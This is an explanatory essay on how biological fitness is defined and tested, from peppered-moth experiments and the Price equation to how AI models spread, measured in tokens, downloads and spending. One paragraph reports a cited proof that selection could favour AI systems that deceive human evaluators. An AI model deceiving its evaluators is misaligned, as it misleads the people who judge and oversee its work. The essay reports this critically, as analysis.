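The symbols are less forbidding than they look:

- $\omega$ is one possible line of descent, a complete history of the individual's descendants, and $\Omega$ is the set of all such histories.
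- $\Pr(\omega)$ is the probability of that history.
- $\phi(\omega,t)$ is the number of descendants alive at time $t$ in that history.
- $\ln$ is the natural logarithm, which turns multiplication into addition.

The integral averages the logarithm of the number of descendants over all the histories, weighted by probability. Dividing by $t$ gives the average growth per unit of time, and taking the limit as $t$ goes to infinity gives $g$, the long-run growth rate of the logarithm. Raising $e$ (about 2.718) to the power $g$ undoes the logarithm, so $F$ is a multiplier again.

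In each generation, type B's coin toss raises the logarithm of its numbers by ln 1 = 0 or ln 3 ≈ 1.099 with equal probability, so the average rise is 0.549. Over $t$ generations the average total rise is 0.549$t$. Dividing by $t$ gives $g$ = 0.549, which corresponds to a growth factor of $e^{0.549}$ ≈ 1.73 per generation. The same calculation for type A gives a factor of 2. These factors are geometric means, and they follow from the formula without a separate choice of which average to use.

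The formula also handles cases where counting offspring fails. Suppose two animals each leave two young and then die, but one breeds at age five and the other at ten. Because the formula measures growth over time rather than per generation, the early breeder's line grows by about 15% a year and the late breeder's by about 7%. When variance is small and nothing is delayed beyond one generation, the formula reduces to roughly the expected number of offspring. Biologists already use an equivalent measure for whole populations, and Pence and Ramsey cite its success in estimating the growth of striped bass in the Potomac River.

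Pence and Ramsey's formula makes fitness, $F$, zero if there is any chance of extinction, however small, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The result seems right in their example, which compares an organism whose descendants each leave exactly 1 offspring with one whose descendants each have an even chance of leaving 0 or 2. Both have an expected 1 offspring, but the second line is almost certain to die out eventually. The formula gives the first a fitness of 1 and the second a fitness of 0. But the formula would also give 0 to an organism with a 99% chance of leaving a hundred offspring and a 1% chance of leaving none and, read literally, to every real animal.

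Pence and Ramsey admit that their assumption about survival is unrealistic, and suggest treating a line as extinct once it falls below some small size. The resulting fitness values depend heavily on how this is done. If an extinct line counts as a fixed tiny number instead of zero, its logarithm is finite, and dividing it by $t$ gives a value that approaches zero as $t$ grows. Both organisms in their example then have a fitness of exactly 1, so the measure doesn't capture the difference they wanted it to.

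The limit may also fail to exist, because if a population's dynamics are chaotic, its average growth may never settle to one value. Crowding is a further problem, because the formula assumes that growth does not depend on how many individuals there already are. In a habitat that can hold a million animals, the logarithm of a line's size can never exceed 13.8, so dividing by an ever larger $t$ gives a limit of zero, and every line that is certain to survive has a fitness of exactly 1. The number of people who could use an AI model is also limited. Pence and Ramsey present their formula as the simple case and say that more elaborate mathematics can deal with crowding and chaos.

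Critics also object to the infinite horizon. Takacs and Bourrat (2021), in *Fitness: static or dynamic?*, doubt that such a measure will match the fitness differences that drive selection over one to a hundred generations. Red-headed Gouldian finches, for example, are aggressive and spread easily among black-headed ones, but do much worse once they are common because they become poorer parents. Biologists can predict these short-term changes from recent breeding figures, without forecasting the infinite future. Pence and Ramsey defend the measure by arguing that a definition can refer to the distant future without implying foresight, just as the half-life of uranium does. That answers the charge of incoherence, but the measure may still be of little use to someone studying finches.

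Doulcier and colleagues add that averaging over environments makes no sense if earlier conditions will never recur. Measuring fitness over a longer period doesn't help much, since mutation and the organisms' own effects on their surroundings blur the differences that the measure was supposed to detect. They conclude that no general value of fitness can both explain and predict.

### Choosing the measure after the winner is known

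If no single measure is always right, someone has to choose one, and that choice could make the explanation circular again. Suppose that type B gets seven 3s in ten generations and finishes with 2,187 individuals to A's 1,024. B has about a 17% chance of doing at least this well. A biologist committed to the geometric mean would have to say that A was fitter and B was lucky. A less scrupulous biologist could see that B had the larger variance, add a bonus for variance to Brandon's blank and call B fitter. If A had won, she would have added a penalty instead. "The fitter type won" would then be true whatever happened, and the explanation would be as circular as it was when fitness meant the number of offspring.

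A biologist can still properly choose a measure of fitness after the contest is over, as long as she would have chosen the same measure if the other type had won. She can do this by relying on facts that don't reveal the winner, such as whether the same chance events affect all members of a type together, how large the population is and whether it has room to grow.

Biologists have a procedure of this kind. *On geometric mean fitness*, a reply to a paper by Takacs and Bourrat, argues that no measure is universally correct, but that one can be chosen on principle for a given model. The measure should give the highest score to a type that no rare newcomer can displace once that type makes up the whole population. A theorist can check this in the model without knowing which type won in the field. The right measure depends on the model's assumptions. When coral reef fish compete by lottery for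 a limited number of sites, the geometric mean predicts the winner well in large populations, but the probability that a rare variant will take over is a better predictor in small ones. This supports the biologist Steven Frank's (2011) warning that the slogan "natural selection maximizes geometric mean fitness" misleads as often as it helps.

One can also cheat by choosing the time horizon after seeing the results. Beatty and Finsen described a trait that produces more offspring than its rival at first, then fewer, and eventually none. Either trait could be called fitter, depending on the horizon. Sober compares two babies, one more likely to reach the age of 20 and the other more likely to reach 60, which is no contradiction as long as we say which age we mean. Similarly, one AI model could have better prospects over a month and another over three years, so a claim that either is fitter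 needs to include the period.

Even a well-chosen formula needs probabilities, and estimating them from census results can make the reasoning circular again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which earlier censuses showed one type outbreeding another by 7 to 3, but the latest shows them level. The 7 to 3 ratio may reflect the true difference in fitness and the latest result luck, or the earlier results may have been luck. If censuses are the only evidence of fitness, looking at still earlier ones raises the same question. The encyclopedia overstates the difficulty a little, because one type is unlikely to come out ahead by luck for twenty generations in a row. But even a long series of censuses would not show whether the trait in question caused the difference or only accompanied the cause, which a biologist has to find out by studying how the trait works.

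## The general principle as a template for specific hypotheses

A biologist who studies how camouflage works may find that it protects moths or that it doesn't. It is harder to say what she could find out about the *principle of natural selection*, the general statement that fitter organisms probably leave more offspring. In Brandon's form it runs roughly as follows:

> If *x* is fitter than *y* in environment *E*, then probably *x* will leave more offspring than *y* in *E*.

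The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fitness gives an early propensity definition in which "fitter" means having a better than even chance of leaving more offspring. The principle then becomes "if *x* has a better than even chance of leaving more offspring than *y*, then *x* will probably leave more". Only the rule that we should expect what is likely connects the two halves, and that rule applies equally to dice and the weather.

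If "fitter" means having a higher expected number of offspring, the principle is less trivial, but only because it is sometimes false. Sober's population of ten has an even chance each year of tripling or dying out. After three years, its expected size is higher than that of a population that always stays at ten, but it will probably have died out. We can work out when the principle holds by arithmetic, without observing any animals.

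Observations would hardly count against the general principle. If a coin that everybody believed to be fair landed heads 90 times out of 100, a statistician would conclude that the coin was biased, not that probability theory was wrong. If the supposedly fitter of two types kept losing, a biologist would likewise conclude that somebody had misjudged their fitness.

The philosopher Kenneth Waters based an argument on this in 1986. Mills and Beatty had tried to show that Darwinian explanations are not circular, but the critics' main complaint was that the principle itself is either tautological or untestable. Waters argued that the propensity interpretation cannot save the principle from that complaint. He did not think this damaged Darwin's theory, because in his view the principle isn't part of it. The theory includes the idea that some organisms are fitter than others, and biologists infer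 from this that the fitter ones will probably reproduce more. Similarly, a doctor who thinks a patient has an 80% chance of recovery expects her to recover, and doesn't need a law of medicine that patients who are likely to recover probably will.

Cooper describes the received view that the theory of natural selection seems to lack empirical content because of this one central principle. If Waters is right, the theory can do without the principle its critics attacked. One reply to Waters was that biologists need the principle because it guides discovery and unifies their explanations of very different organisms. That may be a good reason to keep the principle, but it doesn't make it testable.

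### Filling in the blanks

Brandon kept the principle but treated it as a *schema*, a sentence with blanks that a biologist fills in for each case. In his 1990 book he regards the theory of natural selection as a prescription for a research programme, so its central claims need not be testable. Once the biologist has specified the population, the environment and the appropriate measure of fitness, she has a principle that applies only to that case and can be false.

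Philosophers who regard theories as collections of models have a similar view. They treat each completed version of the principle as the definition of a kind of system. Biologists then have to find out which populations fit the definition, just as a surveyor has to find out whether a particular field is a triangle.

The encyclopedia's entry objects that the completed versions are so alike that something should explain what they have in common. It also mentions Sober's alternative, that the principle is a necessary truth but can still help explain things. Similarly, fifteen tennis players cannot all play singles at once because 15 is odd. It is a necessary truth that 15 is odd, but this explains why someone is left out only when combined with the fact that 15 players turned up. On both Sober's and Brandon's views, what we learn about the world comes from the particular facts.

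Completing the schema gives a *trait-advantage hypothesis*, a claim that a specific trait increases reproduction (or, for an AI system, adoption) in a specific environment for a stated reason.

A claim about selection has to specify the environment. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, Brandon defines natural selection as differential reproduction due to differential fitness "within a common selective environment", and illustrates the last phrase with two pairs of plants. In the first pair, one variety sets more seed because it germinates faster, grows taller and shades the other, which is selection. In the second pair, the two varieties would do equally well in the same soil, but by chance more seeds of one variety land on ground contaminated with lead. That variety sets less seed because of where its seeds fell, not because of any trait of the plants, so Brandon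 counts the result as a type of drift. Biologists distinguish the two possibilities by growing both varieties in the same plot. Alder, the model that became a default by a coin toss, had an advantage due to chance, like the plants whose seeds mostly missed the contaminated ground.

### The peppered moth

The dark moths of industrial England are the most famous case of a completed schema. The peppered moth flies at night and spends the day motionless on trees. The usual form is whitish with black speckles. A black form appeared in Manchester in 1848, and by 1895 it made up 98% of the city's peppered moths. The entomologist J. W. Tutt suggested in the 1890s that pollution had covered the bark in soot and killed its pale lichens, so birds overlooked the black moths and ate the pale ones. He thus specified a trait (dark wings), an environment (sooty woods) and a reason (birds that hunt by sight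 miss the dark moths).

Many naturalists doubted that birds ate resting moths in any numbers. In *Selection Experiments on Industrial Melanism in the Lepidoptera*, Kettlewell (1955) wrote that in over 25 years of enquiry he had found no one in Britain who had seen a bird take a camouflaged moth from a matching background. He began by measuring camouflage separately from survival. Observers judged from two yards away whether a moth was conspicuous, then paced out the distance at which it merged with the bark. On oaks in a polluted wood near Birmingham, they rated 358 of 366 dark moths as inconspicuous, but only 17 of 154 pale ones.

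Kettlewell next put moths in an aviary with two great tits. The birds ignored the moths for the first two hours, but then learned quickly. In one later trial, they ate all eight conspicuous moths and four of the nine well-hidden ones in 40 minutes.

In the summer of 1953 he released 630 male moths in the Birmingham wood, including 46 of an intermediate form. He marked each with a dot of paint on its underside, where birds would not see it, and set out lamps and caged females to recapture the survivors. In 1955 he ran a similar experiment in an unpolluted wood in Dorset, where lichen covered the trees. The table gives the results of both experiments and of a later study by the geneticist Michael Majerus.

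| Experiment | Dark moths | Pale moths |
|---|---|---|
| Kettlewell, polluted wood: recaptured | 123 of 447 (27.5%) | 18 of 137 (13.1%) |
| Kettlewell, unpolluted wood: recaptured | 34 of 488 (7.0%) | 62 of 496 (12.5%) |
| Majerus, unpolluted garden: still there four hours after sunrise | 242 of 342 (70.8%) | 3,559 of 4,522 (78.7%) |

The Dorset figures come from Kettlewell's own account in Scientific American's *Darwin's Missing Evidence* (1959), which counts the intermediate form as dark.

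A recapture rate can differ from a survival rate, so Kettlewell considered three other reasons why more dark moths were recaptured in Birmingham. They might have been more attracted to the lamps, but the caged females attracted the same mixture of forms. They might have lived longer, but the forms lived about equally long in the laboratory. The pale moths might have left the area, but traps 200 yards or more away caught the same mixture as the traps nearby. He and his helpers also watched a robin and a hedge sparrow picking moths off the trees. When he and the zoologist Niko Tinbergen filmed birds feeding in 1955, 43 of the 58 moths eaten in Birmingham were pale, while 164 of the 190 eaten in Dorset were dark.

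The experiments had weaknesses. Kettlewell placed the moths on trunks in daylight, though he himself suspected that they usually rested under boughs, and he released so many that birds may have learned to look for them. Majerus designed his study to avoid these problems but died before publishing it. Cook, Grant and colleagues analysed his results in *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth* (2012). From 2002 to 2007, Majerus released 4,864 moths in a garden near Cambridge, keeping the proportion of dark moths close to the local one. Each night he put single moths into 12 net sleeves around randomly chosen branches and let them settle where they liked. He removed the sleeves before dawn and counted the moths still there four hours after sunrise. Moths rarely fly by day, so he presumed that birds had eaten the missing ones, and through binoculars he saw them eat about a quarter of these.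 He also climbed the trees and found 135 wild moths at rest, 35% of them on trunks, which suggests that Kettlewell's placement was not so unnatural.

Dark moths disappeared at a higher rate than pale ones in five of the six years. Allowing for differences between years, Cook and colleagues estimated that a dark moth's chance of surviving the day was 9% lower than a pale moth's, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 16%. A result this strong would be unlikely if predation made no difference between the forms (*p* = 0.003). Over three days, a 9% daily disadvantage compounds to about 25%. The actual decline of the dark form implies a disadvantage of 10% to 20% per generation, so predation is more than enough to explain it.

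Almost every part of Tutt's hypothesis could have turned out false. Birds might have ignored resting moths, or eaten both forms equally. The dark moths might have survived better in Dorset too, which would have suggested that they were just tougher. The difference in survival might have been too small to matter. The dark form might also have stayed common after Britain cleaned up its air in the second half of the twentieth century. Instead, on the Wirral peninsula near Liverpool, it fell from about 90% of the population in 1970 to under 20% in 1995. If the hypothesis had failed in any of these ways, biologists would have given up the claim that dark moths were fitter in sooty woods because birds overlooked them, but not the principle that fitter organisms probably leave more offspring.

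The predation experiments do not establish that dark moths were fitter overall, since they cover only part of the moth's life. Brandon imagines a wood where dark adults survive twice as well as pale ones, but pale caterpillars survive twice as well as dark ones. Birds would still eat mostly pale moths, but neither form would leave more offspring. So it matters that the experiments also match the long-term changes in the population. Even then, camouflage may not fully explain those changes, and Kettlewell thought it almost certainly didn't, because the dark form may also have been hardier.

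### Selection of dark moths, selection for camouflage

When a gene spreads, all its effects spread with it, including useless ones. To deal with this, Sober distinguished *selection for* from *selection of* in 1984. There is selection for a trait if having it causes success in survival and reproduction, and there is selection of whatever increases as a result. He illustrated the distinction with a toy tube containing balls of several sizes and discs with holes that let only the smallest balls through to the bottom. If all the smallest balls are green and no others are, shaking the tube selects green balls. But the selection is for small size, because painting the balls differently would not change which ones fell through.

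The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that the theory of natural selection can make this distinction. He set out the argument in a 2007 essay and extended it in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), written with the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini. Polar bears are white, and they also match their surroundings. If every bear with one trait also has the other, both traits are equally correlated with survival. A breeder could select for one trait and not the other, because a breeder can think about bears that are white but conspicuous. Nature has no mind, and Fodor argued that there are no general laws of selection that could distinguish the traits instead. He concluded that the theory cannot determine which trait the bears were selected for.

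Fodor objected that the theory doesn't identify which of the traits caused the bears' success. He did not deny that one of them did, or that scientists could discover which. When Sober appealed to the toy, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini replied that we can answer the question from the toy's design, since we know that its holes respond to size, without any general theory of selection. The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Ned Block answered that the two traits differ because one caused the success and the other didn't, and that nobody had expected the theory to supply a further mechanism.

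Fodor is right that the general principle cannot separate correlated traits. But this is a serious fault only if the principle is supposed to be the explanation, and on the views of Waters and Brandon it is not. We can separate the traits in the toy because we know about its holes and balls, and knowing about birds and bark can let us do the same for the moths.

An experimenter can separate traits that always go together in nature by changing one and leaving the other alone. Kettlewell separated darkness from camouflage by releasing dark moths in two woods. The moths were equally dark in both, but they matched the bark and did better only in the polluted wood. Selection therefore favored them for matching the background rather than for being dark.

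The gene for dark wings may also alter the moth's behaviour and the hardiness of its caterpillars. Walton and Stevens (2018), in *Avian vision models and field experiments determine the survival value*, excluded these effects by using artificial moths. They printed the wing patterns of museum specimens on paper, added edible pastry bodies, and pinned 500 of these targets to lichen-covered trees in unpolluted woods. After 48 hours, an estimated 64% of the pale targets had survived, compared with 43% of the dark ones. Because the targets differed only in appearance, that must explain the difference in survival. The pastry matched the dark targets less well than the pale ones, but this flaw is small because the wings covered seven times the area of the body.

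Walton and Stevens also measured the moths' camouflage using a model of birds' colour vision. A score near 1 means a bird could not tell the moth from its background. Against lichen, the pale moths averaged about 3 for colour and the dark moths 8. Critics of the theory had asked for this kind of independent evidence of fitness.

### An equation that fits any data

Mathematics can make a selection claim look better supported than it is. The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in the early 1970s, is a general formula for how the average of any trait changes in a population. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it as a first step towards a model of AI systems that design their successors. In slightly different notation it is

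$$\Delta\bar z = \operatorname{Cov}\left(\frac{w}{\bar w},\, z\right) + \sum_i s_i'\,(z_i' - z_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is the trait value of type $i$, $w_i$ is the factor by which the type grows, and $\bar w$ is the average growth factor. The type's share after the change is $s_i'$, and its new trait value is $z_i'$. The first term is a covariance, which is positive if types with high values of the trait tend to grow faster and negative if they tend to grow more slowly. The second term covers changes within the types.

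Suppose three AI models make up a market, and their prices, in dollars per million tokens, stay the same all year:

| Model | Price | Share before | Share after | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 50% | 40% | 0.80 |
| B | 4 | 30% | 40% | 1.33 |
| C | 2 | 20% | 20% | 1.00 |

The average price, weighted by share, was (0.5 × 10) + (0.3 × 4) + (0.2 × 2) = 6.6 dollars at the start of the year. By the end it had fallen by 0.6 dollars, to (0.4 × 10) + (0.4 × 4) + (0.2 × 2) = 6.0 dollars.

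To find the covariance, take how far each model's growth factor is from the average of 1, multiply by how far its price is from the average of 6.6, and weight the result by the model's initial share:

- Model A: 0.5 × (−0.2) × 3.4 = −0.34
- Model B: 0.3 × 0.333 × (−2.6) = −0.26
- Model C: 0.2 × 0 × (−4.6) = 0

The total is exactly −0.6. The second term is zero because no model changed its price, so the covariance accounts for the whole fall.

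The covariance would be −0.6 whatever had caused the shares to change, so it doesn't show that selection for low prices lowered the average price by 60 cents. Customers might have left A because it was expensive, because it kept breaking down, or because a phone maker had installed B. If the models' names had ten, four and two letters, the same calculation would give a covariance of −0.6 between growth and name length, but that wouldn't show that customers were choosing short names.

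The equation follows from the definitions of an average and a growth factor, so no sales figures could contradict it, but they can count against a hypothesis about price. If customers were simply moving to cheaper models, C should have gained the most, but its share didn't change. This counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, though C may have been too inaccurate for most customers.

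The equation is still useful as bookkeeping. Suppose A had also cut its price from 10 dollars to 8. The average would have fallen by 1.4 dollars, and the equation would split that into 0.6 dollars from the change in shares and 0.8 dollars from the price cut. Finding out why the shares changed would take other evidence.

The same caution applies to theorems built on such equations. Harris proves that, under the other assumptions of his model, selection will favour both ability and deception if deceiving human evaluators adds to an AI system's reproductive fitness beyond what its real ability contributes. The proof doesn't establish whether deception adds to fitness in a particular market, which depends on how the evaluators there check the systems' work.

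### A four-part test for claims about AI

A claim that selection favours some kind of AI system works as a trait-advantage hypothesis if it has four parts:

1. **A named trait.** It must be possible to tell which systems have the trait without looking at how widely they have spread. Tutt named dark wings.
2. **A named environment.** The description must not give away the winner. "Woods with sooty bark" is acceptable, but "woods that favour dark moths" would make the claim true by definition.
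3. **A stated reason for the advantage.** Investigators can then check the reason separately, as Kettlewell did when he watched what birds ate.
4. **A result that would refute it.** Someone has to say in advance what would count as failure, such as dark moths surviving no better than pale ones on blackened bark.

"Selection favours the AI models that are best adapted to the market" fails on all four. "Best adapted" is a placeholder for a trait, and "the market" could be any group of buyers. The sentence gives no reason for the advantage. Somebody can also call any model that gains users the best adapted.

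One specific hypothesis is that, among companies that buy models for customer-service chat and can switch easily, a model that starts to answer within one second will gain share over six months from an equally accurate, equally priced model that takes five seconds, because customers abandon slow chats. The trait is speed, which we can measure with a stopwatch before anyone buys the model. The hypothesis also includes a specific group of buyers and a reason. It would be false if the slower model kept or increased its share.

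As with the moths, the effect of speed might be confused with that of other traits, since the faster model might also be more polite or have a better-known developer. An experimenter could isolate speed by offering companies the same model under two unfamiliar names, with a four-second delay added to one. If customers abandoned both versions equally often, the stated reason would be wrong even if the faster one gained share. If companies were just as willing to keep using the delayed version, speed would not be the advantage stated in the sentence.

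## What is copied, where, and how copies are counted

The hypothesis that faster customer-service models gain share leaves undefined what counts as one model and what total the share is measured against. Kettlewell didn't have this problem, because a moth is easy to tell from its offspring and each moth counts once. With AI, several things could multiply, and one can spread while another declines.

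### Six things that could have fitness

| Candidate | What reproduction would be | What the copy inherits |
|---|---|---|
| Set of weights | Somebody copies the file | Every number in the file, and so nearly all of the model's behaviour |
| Running instance (one copy of a model at work on a computer) | An operator starts another | The weights, but not what the first instance has read since it started, unless somebody saves it |
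| Model family, such as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet | The developer releases a new version | The name, many of the customers, and usually much of the design and data |
| Design technique, such as *quantization* (storing weights less precisely so that a model takes up less memory) | Another developer adopts it | The method, with or without any weights |
| Behavioural trait, such as giving short answers | A later model has the same habit | A tendency, passed on through weights, training data or imitation |
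| Company | Staff leave to found another company | People and methods |

Which AI ranks first can depend on whether usage is counted by model or by company. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers the company's AI Gateway, a service that passes requests from business applications to many developers' models. In July 2026, V4 Flash, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, processed more tokens there than any other model, but Anthropic ranked first among companies with 30% of tokens, and DeepSeek ranked second with about a quarter.

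The unit also matters when a developer replaces its own product. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one interface. They found that new Claude Sonnet models took usage mainly from older Sonnet models and had little effect on rivals. A fitter competitor displaced the old Sonnet if each set of weights is counted separately, but the Sonnet family as a whole lost nothing.

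Even a set of weights can be hard to track. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 first appeared on OpenRouter as "Optimus Alpha", and Demirer and colleagues treated the two as separate models, although they were as alike as Alder and Birch. Many companies also sell access to identical open weights. In late 2025, 14 open models were each available from at least ten providers. In about 14% of daily observations, a provider ran a model more than five times as fast as the slowest provider of the same model. Speed therefore depends on the provider as well as the model, so the customer-service hypothesis is about services rather than weights.

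A model can also inherit from several others. When developers *distil* a large model, they train a smaller one to imitate its outputs, so the smaller model inherits behaviour but no weights. It may get its design from a second model and its data from a third. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, argue that the more innovations pass between lineages, the more tangled the lines of descent become and the less the process resembles standard Darwinian evolution. They also class empires as a marginal case, because empires grow at different rates without clearly reproducing. Companies seem similar.

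These difficulties don't rule out talk of fitness. Different claims may need different units, but anyone making a claim has to specify its unit and support it with counts of that unit.

### Counts that disagree

The usual measures of spread are tokens, revenue, downloads, likes, derived models and users, but only some of these count copies. Downloads count copies of a file, and derived models are something like its offspring, while tokens measure work done and revenue measures what customers paid for it.

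Download and like counts come from Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish open-weight models. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two counts for 66,909 models and found a Spearman's rank correlation of 0.36. This correlation is 1 if both counts put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated, so a model's rank on one count is a poor guide to its rank on the other.

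The two counts differ partly because likes were cumulative, while downloads covered only 30 days. Software also often downloads models automatically, whereas likes come from people who want to show approval. Quantized versions made up 31.1% of the models in the bottom 80% by likes but only 14.7% of those in the top tenth, while by downloads the difference was negligible. Wu and colleagues suggest that people download a quantized version to use it but don't think of it as a separate model to like. A researcher using likes could therefore conclude that selection doesn't favour quantized models, while one using downloads could find no clear difference.

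Tokens and revenue disagree for a simple arithmetical reason:

$$\text{share of spending} = \text{share of tokens} \times \frac{\text{model's price per token}}{\text{average price per token}}$$

Cheap models have a larger share of use when it is counted in tokens than when it is counted in revenue. V4 Flash processed nearly a fifth of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in July, but at a sixteenth of the average price it accounted for little more than 1% of spending. The four open-weight developers that Vercel tracks together had 36% of tokens and 8.6% of spending, while Anthropic had 30% of tokens and 65% of spending. (Vercel values all use at list prices, so these are not exact revenues.) Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found a similar pattern on OpenRouter, where closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, processed 80% of tokens but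 took over 95% of revenue.

Tokens can also be counted in more than one way. In early 2025, according to *Demand for LLMs* (2025), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the most input tokens on OpenRouter, but Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the most output tokens. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) adds the two together and includes the tokens that some models generate while reasoning. A model that uses more tokens can therefore look fitter than one that does the same job with fewer. Moonshot built Kimi K3 for long tasks, so it used about twelve times as many tokens per request as its predecessor, K2.5. Even with the same number of requests, its token count would have been about twelve times as high.

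Counting users gives yet another result. In Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), the number of customers using GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, grew much faster than its token volume in the two weeks after release. Many customers were presumably trying it on small jobs first.

Each count also leaves something out. OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market that Nagle and Yue study, and their figures exclude chat subscriptions, fine-tuned models and models that people run on their own machines. Counts of downloads and derived models mostly leave out closed models, because outsiders cannot get the weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI lost their dominance to independent developers, community groups and Chinese companies, based on weekly Hugging Face downloads from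 2020 to 2025. OpenAI's decline in those downloads is not evidence that fewer people were using ChatGPT.

With so many counts available, almost any model can look fit on at least one. V4 Flash looks fit by July's tokens, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 by spending, where it came first, Kimi K3 by growth, and GLM 5.2 by new customers. If six counts were unrelated, a typical model would have a 98% chance of being in the top half on at least one, and a 47% chance of being in the top tenth on at least one. Real counts overlap, so the true chances are lower, but someone who picks the count after seeing the figures can still usually find a flattering one.

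The remedy is to choose the count in advance, based on what the hypothesis predicts. Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's share of tokens rose from under 1% to 17% in a month, while its share of spending stayed near 1%. This fits the hypothesis that low prices attract use, but not the hypothesis that they attract spending. Someone who had predicted only that "cheap models will spread" could treat the same data as a success or a failure, depending on whether they counted tokens or spending.

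### The dispute over cultural fitness

Researchers who study cultural evolution have similar problems. A *meme*, in the original sense, is a unit of culture that people copy, such as a tune or a joke. The biologist David Sloan Wilson warned in 1999 that we learn nothing by calling the opening notes of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony a powerful meme only because they are common. *Is cultural fitness hopelessly confused?*, a 2015 paper by the philosophers Ramsey and De Block, defends the idea of cultural fitness against several objections. Its replies work better for some AI problems than for others.

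One objection is that culture has no clear generations, since an old fashion can come back after everyone has abandoned it. Ramsey and De Block reply that we can measure change over a period of time instead, as biologists often do for species that breed repeatedly. This also works for AI models, since we can compare a model's use in June and July even if its developer can bring it back after withdrawing it.

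Distinguishing reproduction from growth is a harder problem. Ramsey and De Block imagine a T-shirt design that exists as several drawings and computer files. The manufacturer makes many shirts but sells only 5% of them. Later the shirt becomes popular with Belgian arthouse film fans, who buy twenty each because a director they admire wears it. We could count drawings, shirts made, shirts sold or people. Ramsey and De Block count people, once each, just as a botanist who wants to know whether white foxgloves are spreading counts plants rather than flowers.

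Ramsey and De Block's rule helps with counting downloads. If a company's test system downloads the same weights every night, the extra downloads are more like extra flowers on one plant than new plants. The rule works less well for running instances. Nineteen spare T-shirts in a drawer have little effect on anyone, but ten thousand instances working for one company may have more effect than ten thousand people who each try a model once. It is also unclear whether the "individual" should be a person, a company or an application. Ramsey and De Block allow exceptions, such as counting cigarettes if each one smoked affects whether other people take up smoking, and such exceptions may be common for AI.

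They also separate a cultural item's *transmissibility*, the chance that someone who encounters it will adopt it, from its *stickiness*, the chance that someone who has adopted it will keep it. Suppose that each month 30% of the companies not using a catchy AI model adopt it, but half of its users drop it. In a separate market, 10% of non-users adopt a sticky model each month, and 5% of its users drop it. After one month the catchy model has 30% of its market and the sticky one 10%. After six months they have about 37% and 42%, and in the long run the catchy model stays near 37% while the sticky one reaches 67%. If models typically last only a few months before something better replaces them, transmissibility may matter more than stickiness.

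The last objection, made by Strimling, Enquist and Eriksson in 2009, is that cultural fitness can be inconsistent. One variant can be equal in fitness to each of two others, even though one of those two beats the other. Ramsey and De Block reply that biology has similar cases. Among side-blotched lizards, orange-throated males beat blue-throated ones, blue beat yellow, and yellow beat orange. A comparison of fitness holds only for a particular set of competitors and conditions. This removes the inconsistency, but such comparisons are hard to apply to AI in practice because the competitors rarely stay the same for long.

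Ramsey and De Block claim only that cultural fitness is a coherent idea, not that theories using it explain much. Daniel Nettle remarks in *Hanging On To The Edges* (2017) that after about forty years of discussion, social science journals are still not full of calculations of cultural fitness. A concept of AI fitness could likewise be coherent but hard to measure.

### One release in a changing market

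A company releases a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) only once, just as an animal lives only once. By the time we have enough data to estimate the model's prospects, it has different rivals. On OpenRouter, the leading model usually kept its place for only a few months. The ten leading models in December 2025 had 20% of the market four months earlier, and none of them existed ten months earlier. On Vercel's gateway, models that had not been there six months before processed 81% of the tokens in July 2026.

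What counts as the environment can also be unclear. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and within four days the gateway's customers were sending it 22 requests for every 100 they sent to Opus 4.8. On 12 June a US export-control directive took effect, and Anthropic withdrew the model until 1 July. With the same weights, Fable 5 had excellent prospects of spreading in June if we leave the directive out of the environment, but almost none for most of the month if we include it.

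When Fable 5 returned, its daily volume went back almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July were new to it. This may look like a recovery if we count volume and an almost complete turnover if we count teams, though few teams probably had time to try it in June.

Philosophers call this difficulty the *reference class problem*: the probability we assign to an event depends on which cases we group it with. If we describe Fable 5's environment in every detail, including the directive, its rivals and the week's news, only one release has ever met the description. Our only direct evidence of the model's propensity is then what actually happened to it, so in practice we are measuring realised fitness again. If we describe the environment loosely, as "the AI market in 2026", we group together situations in which the same model would have had very different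 prospects.

One solution is to study traits that many models share. We cannot release Fable 5 a thousand times, but we can check whether quantized models gain more downloads than unquantized ones of similar size and age. Sober proposed the same solution for animals. It doesn't work for a trait that only one model has, such as being the first to do something.

Another approach is to treat the market as many small ones. In June 2026, Google's models processed 57% of the gateway's tokens for personal assistants but less than 2% of those for coding agents, so one developer's models can face very different environments in the same month. Each group of buyers is a kind of trial, but the trials are not independent because buyers read the same news and rankings. If results in any two markets have a correlation of 0.2, a hundred markets provide only about as much information about a model's average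 success as five independent ones would. And if the buyers want different things, an average across them may not describe any actual market.

Repeated releases provide a third kind of evidence, because we can test on each new release whether new versions quickly come to account for most of their family's tokens. GLM 5.2 accounted for 76% of its family's tokens in June, barely two weeks after release, and Kimi K3 reached 82% of its family's by the last week of July. But Kimi's older models lost only a little volume while K3 grew, so a new version can account for most of a family's tokens without drawing many customers from older versions.

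The sale of identical weights by different providers may be the closest thing to growing two plants in the same plot. Demirer and colleagues used day-to-day differences in providers' prices for the same model to estimate how price affects use. Because the weights were the same, differences between models could not explain the result, though differences in providers' speed and reliability still might. They found that a 10% price cut raised a provider's tokens for that model by slightly more than 10% in the short run. At that rate, a provider that cuts its price gains use but hardly any revenue, so whether the lower price made its service fitter depends on whether we count use or revenue.

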